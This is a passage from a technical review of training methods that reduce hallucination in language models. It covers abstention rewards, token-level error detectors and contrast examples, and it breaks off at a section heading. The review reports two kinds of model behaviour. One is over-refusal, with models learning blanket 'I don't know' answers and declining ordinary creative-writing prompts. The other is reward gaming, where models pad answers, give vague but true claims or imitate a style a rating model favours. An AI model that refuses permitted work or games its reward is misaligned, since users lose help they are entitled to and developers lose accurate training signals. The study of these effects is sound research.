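Every one of these methods is limited by the model that finds the errors. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) notes that existing approaches largely depend on outside knowledge for this step, so they are hard to apply where no reference text exists. Even with a document at hand, the detector makes mistakes. Human annotators checked the one used for BALTO on 90 answers:

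| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims as hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Locating the wrong tokens in correctly identified claims | 94.6% | 89.8% |

A precision of 81.3% means nearly one in five claims flagged as hallucinated was supported. If the flagged stretches are similar in length, about one correct token is penalised for every four wrong ones. This is far milder than the 12 correct tokens penalised in the mislabelling experiment.

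The share of flagged claims that are actually correct is likely to rise during training, though. If one claim in ten is false at first, the detector's figures imply that it wrongly flags about 2.4% of supported claims. If that rate stays the same while training reduces false claims to one in a hundred, only about 28% of flagged claims will be false. Most penalties would then fall on correct statements, and a developer might do better to stop training before that point. The reported results could not reveal this problem, because the same detector supplied the training labels and later counted the error-free answers.

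Li and colleagues estimate that having the detector identify the exact words that are wrong adds about 1% to the time of a training step, since the detector already checks every claim. The check itself still requires a model with 35 billion parameters to write an analysis of every answer.

A smaller detector could avoid that expense. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a system that trains models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score each token directly, without writing any analysis. It targets reasoning errors in mathematics, for which there is often no document to check against. Four existing models marked the faulty passages in the training answers, and Min and colleagues combined their labels, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with a small reference set. Because wrong tokens are rare,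 the training loss counts them more heavily than correct ones.

On 500 mathematics problems, the largest detector reached an F1 score of 64.6 on answers with errors. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.) The model it started from scored 49.5, and OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the four labelling models, scored 71.4. On fully correct answers, the largest detector accepted 98.7% of tokens and the smallest 94.8%. Penalising sparse errors requires a detector that accepts nearly all correct tokens. If the smallest detector flagged 5.2% of correct tokens on a task like FinLLM-Eval, where 2.77% of tokens are wrong, its false alarms would outnumber the real errors.

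Min and colleagues built TokenHD for detection, and their main experiments did not test it as a training signal. Training with a penalty would also change the model's answers, and the detector did not always work well on answers unlike those it was trained on. They trained it on GPT-4o-mini's answers to mathematics problems. On Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to the same 500 problems, its F1 score fell to 41.4, and on one set of programming tasks it fell to 49.4 for GPT-4o-mini and 22.4 for Gemini. Adding programming data and Gemini's answers to the training set raised the two programming scores to 73.6 and 68.2 but left the score on Gemini's mathematics at 42.5. A developer who based a penalty on such a detector would have to keep checking by hand how well it judges the current model's answers.

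## Setting the size of the penalty and the reward for abstaining

Token-level credit determines which words are penalised, but the developer must also choose the size of the penalty and the reward for saying "I don't know". Training encourages guessing if there is no penalty for errors. If the penalty is too large, the model learns to decline questions it could have answered.

### The threshold scoring rule

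Kalai and colleagues derive the penalty from a confidence threshold $t$, the probability of being right above which the model should answer. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p > t$, so answering scores higher than abstaining only above the threshold. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of naming the right capital has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and should abstain. With an 80% chance, the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so it should answer.

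A developer can get the same effect by setting the reward to 0 for errors and $t$ (here 0.75) for abstentions. GRPO computes the same advantages either way, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

The rule works as intended only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% confident about a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. At $t = 0.75$ it answers them all and averages −0.6 points per question. An underconfident model withholds answers that would have earned points.

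In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found overconfidence in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA and stated the scoring rule with every question. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative average scores, so a model that always abstained would have done better. They did not train the models on the rule. Training on it could reduce the overconfidence, because the reward depends on whether an answer is right, not on the model's confidence.

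### Why a large penalty teaches blanket refusal

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to one question, of which four are right, two are wrong and two are abstentions. The advantages depend on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty for an error | Threshold $t$ | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.76 | +0.15 | −1.68 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +0.65 | +0.42 | −1.72 |

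A penalty nine times as large discourages wrong answers only 14% more strongly. Its main effect is to switch abstention from discouraged to encouraged. Abstentions get a positive advantage whenever the share of right answers among the attempts is below $t$. Here that share is four out of six, or 67%. GRPO therefore applies the threshold rule to the model's observed success rate on each question. If a group contains only two of the three outcomes, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

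Abstention can spread to other questions through the shared weights, probably more easily than any particular answer, because "I don't know" is the same phrase for every question. At a threshold of 0.9, even a question the model gets right 80% of the time pushes it towards abstaining. If the model can't tell which questions it knows, it scores best by abstaining on everything whenever its overall accuracy is below the threshold $t$. A model that always answers and is right 40% of the time averages −0.2 per question at a penalty of 1 and −5 at a penalty of 9.

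Blanket refusal is also hard to reverse. Once all eight responses in a group are abstentions, GRPO has no signal that would train the model to answer again.

An unreliable checker can cause the same collapse at a moderate penalty. If the checker accepts only a share $q$ of right answers and rejects all wrong ones, answering earns a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $p > t/q$. With $t = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, the model needs a chance of being right above about 83%. At the same $t$, if $q$ is below 0.5, abstaining always earns the higher expected reward.

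*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a collapse of this kind. With a language model as the checker, the trained model answered 19.4% of test questions wrongly and abstained on 24.0%. With a rule-based checker, wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the reported scores imply that the model abstained on about 96% and got almost none right. The rule probably rejected many right answers because of their wording.

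### Rewards that treat abstention as an error

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only a correct final answer. This corresponds to $t = 0$, where a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the damage using mathematics problems that are unsolvable because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement fine-tuning reduced the models' refusal rates by more than 80%, and the models confidently gave made-up answers instead.

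Shi and colleagues made unanswerable problems 10% of the training data, which restored much of the model's lost tendency to refuse with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. They report that the benefit extended to factual questions. This is a more demanding test because the capital of an obscure district may be unknown only to the model, whereas a problem that omits a train's speed is unanswerable for everyone. Adding unanswerable problems does not by itself change the incentive on the other 90% of the data, where a guess can still earn a reward and an abstention can't.

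### Three-valued rewards

TruthRL changes that incentive by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the threshold rule with $t = 0.5$. Wei and colleagues trained two models by GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They compared this reward with a two-valued reward that gives −1 for both errors and abstentions. Each cell shows the average percentage of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

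| Model and setting | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

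The two-valued reward almost eliminates abstention, much as Shi and colleagues found for mathematics. The three-valued reward cuts wrong answers by at least 60% compared with the untrained model, but it yields 6 to 10 points fewer right answers than the two-valued reward. In three of the four settings, it also yields slightly fewer right answers than the untrained model. The relative loss is largest on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, where Qwen2.5-7B's right answers without documents fall from 7.9% to 3.6%.

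Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the scores for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The last two columns below show the net score, the percentage of right answers minus the penalty times the percentage of wrong answers.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 3 |
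|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their measure uses a penalty of 1, the same penalty that a reward of 0 trains for. If an error is three times as bad as a right answer is good, a reward of 0.5 does better. The reward should therefore match how harmful errors are in the intended use. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed about six right answers and four wrong ones per 100 questions. About 63% of the removed answers were right, within the 50% to 75% range that the threshold rule predicts.

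The effect on mathematics was small. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. A supervised method called R-Tuning did far worse. It uses "I don't know" as the example answer for every training question that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of the school problems and solved only 2.4%. Some of the difference may be because GRPO can discourage needless abstentions that the model produces during training, while R-Tuning uses only fixed examples.

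The 256 attempts did not help TruthRL either. One variant used them to label questions as unknown and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on those. The net score at a penalty of 1, averaged over the four question sets, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as training changed what the model could answer.

### Rewards for long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a developer has to choose how to combine them into one reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A checking model compares the whole answer with passages from saved web pages. The reward is 0 if the checking model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. This is the threshold rule at its limit, $t = 1$, where answering never has a higher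 expected reward than abstaining.

The KL penalty, with strength $\beta$, has to keep the model answering. For a reward $r$, the ideal policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The probability of every response with a reward of 1 grows by the same factor, so right answers and abstentions keep their original ratio. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 65% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. With a small $\beta$, the ideal policy answers correctly about 86% of the time and abstains about 14%. A real model won't reach this on new questions, because training cannot supply answers it has never checked. Mostly, a habit of abstaining when unsure carries over to those questions.

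Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO on questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They also tested a reward called VeriScore, the proportion of an answer's claims that the documents support. AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model prefers a model's answers when the prompts are general instructions.

| Measure | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
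|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary reward made the model answer much less often but did not measurably reduce its knowledge. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model could still produce the right answers it no longer gave by default.

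In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The similar all-or-nothing reward on FinLLM-Eval removed much more detail by the measure Li and colleagues used. That measure counts all claims, true or false, so the biographies would also have scored badly on it. The biographies also started with far more false claims than the financial answers did.

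Two choices in the experiment affect how far these results can be trusted. Chen and colleagues stopped training if any general test fell by more than 10%, so those tests limited the damage as well as measuring it. The reward penalises only contradictions of the saved pages, so the model could, without penalty, invent details that the pages do not mention. The evaluation of long answers counted unsupported claims as errors and still found fewer of them, so the model does not seem to have relied heavily on this loophole.

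### Shortcuts that each reward leaves open

A model can raise its reward without becoming more accurate, and different rewards permit different shortcuts. Take an answer with nine true claims and one false one:

| Change to the answer | Proportion of supported claims | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
| Add ten true but irrelevant claims | 0.95 | 0 |
| Delete the false claim | 1.00 | 1 |
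| Keep only one vague, true claim | 1.00 | 1 |

Padding an answer raises the proportion but not the binary reward. Neither reward distinguishes a detailed, correct answer from a vague one. Chen and colleagues found that training on VeriScore led to both irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements. When they used the binary reward with $\beta = 0.001$, the model drifted towards short, uninformative answers, and raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. However, their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 and kept its AlpacaEval score, so the $\beta$ needed to prevent the drift may depend on the model or on when training stops.

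Making the reward binary is not enough on its own. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of VeriScore that gave 1 to any answer scoring above 0.5 and 0 to the rest, and answer quality still declined. A model can pass this threshold by padding its answers. An answer with four true and six false claims fails, but adding three irrelevant true claims raises its score to 0.54. A factuality rating from 0 to 10 caused a different problem, because the model learned to write in styles that the rating model scored highly.

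*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from a separate team led by Xilun Chen, combines factual precision, detail and relevance in one reward. The detail term removes the advantage of cutting an answer to one vague claim, and the relevance term removes the advantage of padding. The developer has to decide how much weight to give each term. If detail has too much weight, adding a doubtful claim may increase the reward even when it lowers precision. The VeriScore run in the table rewarded only the proportion of supported claims, so its lower AlpacaEval score is not evidence against the combined reward.

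### An abstention option during supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to adjust, but its objective can include an option to abstain. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes SEAL, a method that adds a rejection token to the vocabulary. When a token in a training example conflicts with the model's knowledge, the objective lets the model put probability on the rejection token instead of becoming confident in the example.

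Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the fact that Benedict is located in Hubbard County, which Gekhman and colleagues classified as Unknown to the model they tested. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the model towards certainty about "Hubbard". SEAL allows part of that probability to go harmlessly to the rejection token. PRISM, the method of Xu and colleagues, also limits confidence in doubtful examples, but the probability it holds back can go to a wrong county.

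SEAL also uses the rejection token's probability during generation, to penalise uncertain continuations. Huang and colleagues tested the method with three models on six sets of short and long questions. They report that the models hallucinated less and largely kept their ability to follow instructions. Since SEAL changes both training and generation, a developer who adopts only the training objective shouldn't expect the full benefit.

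### Stating the penalty in the question

All of these methods train the model to accept the same risk of error on every question, although a wrong answer about a lift's weight limit matters more than one in a pub quiz. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring in the prompt. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75. The ideal model then abstains whenever its chance of being right is below the threshold set by the scoring, which is 0.75 in this example. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration in their earlier preprint.

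Stating the scoring rule in the prompt can also show whether a model abstains because it is unwilling to answer or because it doesn't know. On SimpleQA with no scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it looks better if only accuracy counts. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, o4-mini's accuracy was 20.2%, while GPT-5-mini's rose to 21.8% because it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer.

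Models also respond to a stated penalty, though imperfectly. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues then had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this reduced accuracy for all four frontier models by 3 to 13 points. With a stated rule, it improved their scores at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. It also improved scores when errors had no penalty, but in that case the procedure chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

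These tests used finished models, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model with stated penalties. A developer could do so by varying the penalty from one training question to the next, which would reward the model for adjusting its willingness to answer. But users rarely state a threshold, so the developer would still have to choose a default for ordinary questions.

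## Training examples that isolate one kind of error

The effect of a penalty also depends on the training questions. If they provoke many kinds of error, training affects all of those kinds at once. A developer can instead write questions likely to provoke only one kind, such as questions about a term that does not exist, and mix in very similar questions that the model should answer normally. These similar questions, called contrast examples, limit how far the new behaviour spreads.

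This approach also makes labelling easier. A developer who has made up a term knows that any confident description of it is false, so nobody has to check the answer against a document. Developers can build examples for other kinds of hallucination the same way. To train a model not to describe missing images, a developer could remove the chart from a question about it and reward the model for saying that the chart is missing. The contrast example would be the same question with the chart attached. To train a model not to claim falsely that it used a tool, the developer could have the tool return an error in one example and real results in the other.

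### How a contrast example limits the spread

In the last-layer model described earlier, a training step on one prompt reaches another in proportion to the inner product of their activations. Suppose that every question about a technical term has an activation with two parts at right angles. One part is common to all such questions and has a squared length of 0.8. The other depends on whether the term is real or invented and has a squared length of 0.2. The table shows how far one step moves the model towards abstaining, in invented units:

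| Training step | Effect on questions with an invented term | Effect on questions with a real term |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain on an invented term | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Answer normally on a real term | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Both | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Training a model to abstain on questions about invented terms also pushes it to abstain on questions about real terms, with 80% of the strength. Adding a contrast example, in which the model answers a question about a real term normally, cancels the part of the push common to both and leaves only the difference between real and invented terms. This also reduces the intended effect to a fifth, so training needs more steps. In supervised fine-tuning the two pushes are rarely equal, because the contrast example has a weak effect while the model still answers normally and a stronger one once it begins to abstain on real terms.

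Any other difference between the two groups also remains after the cancellation. If the questions with invented terms are longer on average, the model may learn to abstain on long questions.

### Questions about terms that do not exist

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested this approach in 800 training runs. They began with 909 invented terms and kept the 676 they could not find in three search engines or in Dolma, a large collection of training text. Llama3.1-405B then wrote questions that pair a real term with an invented one. One question is how bad publicity affects a company's reputation during an "information cascade flux". The example answer contrasts the two terms by explaining publicity and then stating that the model has no information about the flux.

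Some questions in the HypoTermInstruct training set contain an invented term, and others contain only real terms. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also created closer matches by replacing the invented term in a question with a real one, but they left these out of training because the swap can produce ungrammatical or meaningless questions. The real-term questions used in training are therefore similar to the invented-term questions, but not nearly identical. The full set has 11,151 questions on 20 topics, 16 of which are used for training, and no term from the training questions appears in the test.

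Each run with the new data has a control run with the same settings and the same number of examples. The control set contains 68,856 general instruction examples, and the experimental set replaces 8,961 of them, or 13%, with HypoTermInstruct. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel drew 100 random LoRA configurations and applied each to the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B. The HypoTerm score measures how often an answer mentions both terms, admits that the invented one is unknown and does not deny the real one. The table gives median differences from the control runs:

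| Model | HypoTerm | FactScore | MMLU | Safety | Instruction following (by prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, base | +0.19% | +0.39% | −0.26% | −1.87% | −0.28% |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruction-trained | +1.15% | +0.86% | −0.26% | −0.58% | −0.46% |
| Gemma3-4B, base | +24.95% | +0.69% | −0.35% | −2.29% | 0.00% |
| Gemma3-4B, instruction-trained | +25.91% | +0.61% | −0.31% | −0.46% | +0.55% |

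The gains in the first two columns are statistically significant for all four models. The MMLU loss is significant for two of them, the instruction-trained Llama and the base Gemma. HypoTermInstruct contains no examples of refusing a harmful request, which may be why safety declined. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel expect later safety training to restore it but did not test this.

The median loss was about 0.3%, but some runs lost much more. In the pair with the largest difference on MMLU, the instruction-trained Gemma scored 32.2% with the new examples and 48.2% without them. A developer who trains only one model therefore can't rely on the median.

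FactScore asks for biographies of real people, so its column is the main evidence that the training affects more than invented terms, but the gains are below 1%. In the pair of runs with the largest FactScore difference, both models wrongly called the singer Liam Payne an actor. The control model then invented film roles, and only about five of its 49 claims were correct. The model trained on HypoTermInstruct stopped after 12 claims, ten of them correct. This is the intended behaviour, but the pair is unusually favourable.

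Contrast examples should also prevent needless refusals. The models became slightly more likely to answer questions with only real terms, by a median of 0.87% to 2.33%. However, these questions came from the same benchmark, and the invented terms have a recognisable style, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". A harder test would use real but obscure technical names in that style, to check whether the model had learned to recognise missing knowledge or only to refuse questions containing that kind of name.

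### Why Gemma gained more than Llama

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel explain the gap by comparing the LoRA updates from the paired runs. In Gemma, the updates with and without the new data were similar in most of the attention weights but differed sharply in the output projection, the matrix that combines the results of the attention heads. They call this "surgical". In Llama, the two updates had a cosine similarity below 0.4 in nearly every module, which they call "systemic". They argue that training spread the correction across Llama's whole adapter, which weakened it and left less capacity for learning to follow instructions.

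If this explanation is right, Llama should gain more at higher ranks, where the adapter has more trainable parameters. The 100 configurations included ranks from 4 to 64, but the paper doesn't report gains by rank. The similarity figures show where the updates differ, but not which of those differences change the answers.

The choice of learning rates probably contributes to the small Llama medians. The rates came from a log-uniform distribution between 0.0000005 and 0.0005, so half of the runs should have had a rate below about 0.000016. That is low for LoRA, and some models may have learned little from either dataset. Gemma's gain may come partly from longer answers. An answer has to mention both terms to score, and Gemma's answers on this benchmark became 42% to 49% longer. But responses that ignored the terms fell by only 3% to 5% on the questions with real terms, so longer answers are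 unlikely to explain most of the 25% gain.

### Is uncertainty separate from knowledge and safety?

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also argue that the models store the new behaviour in an "orthogonal uncertainty vector", separate from knowledge and safety. They trained three linear probes on the models' activations: one to distinguish real from invented terms, one harmful from harmless requests, and one easy from hard questions. Fine-tuning made real and invented terms easier to tell apart, particularly in later layers. The direction for invented terms was almost at right angles to the other two, with average cosines between −0.015 and 0.021.

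Small cosines are weak evidence of separation because almost any two unrelated directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the typical size of the cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

which is about 0.020 for Gemma3-4B's 2,560 dimensions and 0.016 for Llama3.1-8B's 4,096. The reported values are about this size. They rule out a strong overlap between the probe directions but do not show that training created a separate mechanism.

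The result for knowledge raises doubt about whether the vector represents general uncertainty, as its name suggests. General uncertainty should be stronger on hard questions than on easy ones, so its direction should overlap with the direction that separates the two. A vector without that overlap may only detect invented terms. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel did not test whether removing or altering the vector would eliminate the new behaviour while leaving knowledge and safety unchanged. Safety scores also fell, so any separation between the new behaviour and safety was not enough to prevent side effects.

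### Shortcuts in synthetic training data

An earlier method shows how a model can learn the wrong lesson from a narrow task. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SynTra, which trains a model on lists of random names. The model must copy out the first few names that begin with a given letter. Any name not on the list is a hallucination, which a program can detect instantly. Before training, the two 13-billion-parameter models, Orca and Vicuna, gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time.

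Jones and colleagues compared two ways of training. One adjusted all the weights. The other kept them frozen and trained only a series of vectors added to the system message, the standing instructions that precede every prompt. In some runs they also included 50,000 ordinary reading-comprehension prompts, on which a KL penalty kept the model's output close to the original. They then measured hallucination on web search questions, meeting summaries and clinical reports. The table gives the average share of outputs with at least one unsupported statement, according to GPT-4:

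| Trained part | Training data | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| All weights | Names only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| All weights | Names and ordinary prompts | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| System message | Names only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message | Names and ordinary prompts | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Adjusting all the weights gave the best results on the names task but made Orca hallucinate more on the real tasks. Training on names alone made Vicuna hallucinate much more, but adding ordinary prompts to the training led to a small decrease instead. Jones and colleagues suspect that the models learned accidental features of the names task. For example, correct lists of names never contain a line break, and training on names alone often made line breaks rarer in other tasks. A model that avoids line breaks may stop after writing "The items are:".

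Training all of Vicuna's weights on names alone reduced the average number of supported items in its clinical reports from 17.6 to 0.2. Supported items are medical terms and other named items that also appeared in the doctor's conversation. With the system message and ordinary prompts, the average fell only to 15.0, while unsupported items fell from 9.4 to 6.3. For Orca, the same method reduced supported items from 17.2 to 16.9 and unsupported ones from 9.9 to 8.0.

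These are old models, and which part of the model is trained may matter less for newer ones. Ordinary examples are probably still needed. HypoTermInstruct made up only 13% of its training mixture and the rest was general instructions, which may have helped keep the typical side effects small.

### Positive examples that preserve a concept

Contrast examples are especially important when the penalised answer is a single word. Suppose a model that handles images often reports a knife where there is none. If every training image lacks a knife, the model can succeed by answering "No" whenever it is asked about one.

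*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) generates images that lead a model to report an object that isn't there. It starts from a photograph without the object, such as a banana on a plate with no knife, and adjusts a numerical representation of the photograph until the model is likely to report a knife. Two penalties keep the representation close to the original photograph and away from descriptions of a knife. An image generator then turns the representation into a picture, which might show a banana with a stem shaped like the edge of a blade. *GHOST* discards the picture if a separate object detector finds a knife in it. Starting from 9,423 photographs, it produced 2,816 pictures that misled Qwen2.5-VL.

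For a small fine-tuning experiment with LoRA, Yazdan Parast and colleagues combined such pictures with positive examples that do contain the object, so that the model would not forget the concept. They generated the positive examples with the same kind of image generator. Had they used real photographs instead, the model could have learned to answer "No" whenever a picture looked artificial. The table gives the results on tests of hallucination and general ability:

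| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about whether an object is present (POPE, higher is better) | 88.7 | 93.2 |
| Captions that mention an absent object (CHAIR, lower is better) | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| General questions about images (VQAv2) | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Caption quality | 72.8 | 71.5 |

The side effects were small, although caption quality dropped by 1.3 points. The experiment compared the trained model with the untrained model, not with one trained without the positive examples, so it doesn't measure how much those examples helped. Yazdan Parast and colleagues describe the experiment as a "small toy setup".

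Some of the labels are also wrong. When people checked the pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL, 86.3% of their responses agreed that the object was absent. In the rest, they saw the object or were unsure. Training the model to answer "No" in those cases could teach it to overlook real objects.

### Leaving unfamiliar facts out of the training answers

All of these methods add examples of the right behaviour. A developer can also remove the part of an existing example that encourages the error. Training on facts a model doesn't know can make it hallucinate, as Gekhman and colleagues found, so several methods edit the training answers to contain only what the model already knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared four of them on the same 3,468 prompts from OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the model:

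- FLAME replaces the answer to a factual question with one written by the base model itself.
- UNIT_cut, by Tianyi Wu and colleagues, splits the original answer into claims and removes those to which the base model gives a low probability.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answer and keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall Rewrite tests whether the base model can recall each claim in the original answer, then removes the claims it can't.

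For Recall Rewrite, a second model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if answers to at least two questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it. This resembles the SLiCK procedure but also varies the wording. About 79% of the factual claims passed. For 302 prompts, too little of the answer remained, so the second model replaced it with a refusal.

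Becker and colleagues tested the trained models on descriptions of 500 varied subjects (WildHalu) and biographies of 500 people. Each cell gives the number of refusals, the number of supported claims and the share of claims that were supported:

| Training answers | WildHalu | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 / 8,059 / 76.6% | 4 / 5,061 / 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 / 7,882 / 73.0% | 6 / 5,066 / 34.0% |
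| UNIT_cut | 0 / 8,111 / 81.2% | 3 / 5,043 / 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 / 7,842 / 80.1% | 6 / 3,663 / 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 / 6,157 / 84.2% | 252 / 2,561 / 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite gives the highest share of supported claims, but UNIT_cut loses far fewer of them. In the biographies, the figures for UNIT_cut imply that false claims fell from about 9,000 to 6,100, while supported claims fell by 18. Recall Rewrite reduced false claims to about 2,000 but removed half of the supported ones. On WildHalu, it removed about 1,900 supported claims and only 1,300 false ones. FLAME slightly lowered the share of supported claims, probably because the base model's own answers contain falsehoods.

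The gains in the biographies depend heavily on the refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues used 100 refusal examples instead of 302, Recall Rewrite's share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT_cut's.

The normal answers also affect when the model refuses. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the same prompts and 302 refusals but changed which factual claims appeared in the other 1,777 answers. The trained model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies when the base model knew all of these claims, but only four when it knew none of them. The share of supported claims was 51.8% in the first case and 39.1% in the second. The refusal examples seem to be effective only if the answered examples stay within what the model knows. However, the answers with unknown claims were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims compared with 16.5, so familiarity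 was not the only difference between the two versions.

A stronger tendency to refuse also affects questions that have an answer. Becker and colleagues tested this on sets in which half the questions are unanswerable. Their reported precision and recall imply the following refusal rates, with unanswerable questions first and answerable ones second:

| Unanswerable questions | Original answers | UNIT_cut | Recall Rewrite |
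|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a false premise | 57% / 12% | 59% / 17% | 64% / 23% |
| Ask about invented concepts | 44% / 12% | 38% / 14% | 66% / 27% |
| Have nouns replaced by invented ones | 51% / 24% | 62% / 32% | 79% / 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled the rate of needless refusals on all three sets. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, where factual knowledge hardly matters. These refusals explain its 3.2-point drop on that test. Its average over four general tests fell by 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 for UNIT_cut.

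Filtering does not correct errors the model has already learned. One original answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. Recall Rewrite therefore deleted the correct figure, which left nothing in the training example to correct the model's error.

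The filter also removes facts that the model knows. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. Nine of the base model's ten answers gave the right year, but the questions also asked for the city, and the filter removed the claim because three answers named the wrong one. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed, 4.8% had support from at least six of the ten answers, and 19.2% had no answer against them.

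## Rewards read from the model's own activations

Recall Rewrite sampled ten answers to estimate whether a model knew a single claim, and BALTO had a model with 35 billion parameters check every answer. A model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token, may provide similar information with less computation. They can contain evidence that a statement is false even when the text contains no sign of doubt.

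### Why activations can reveal an error that the text hides

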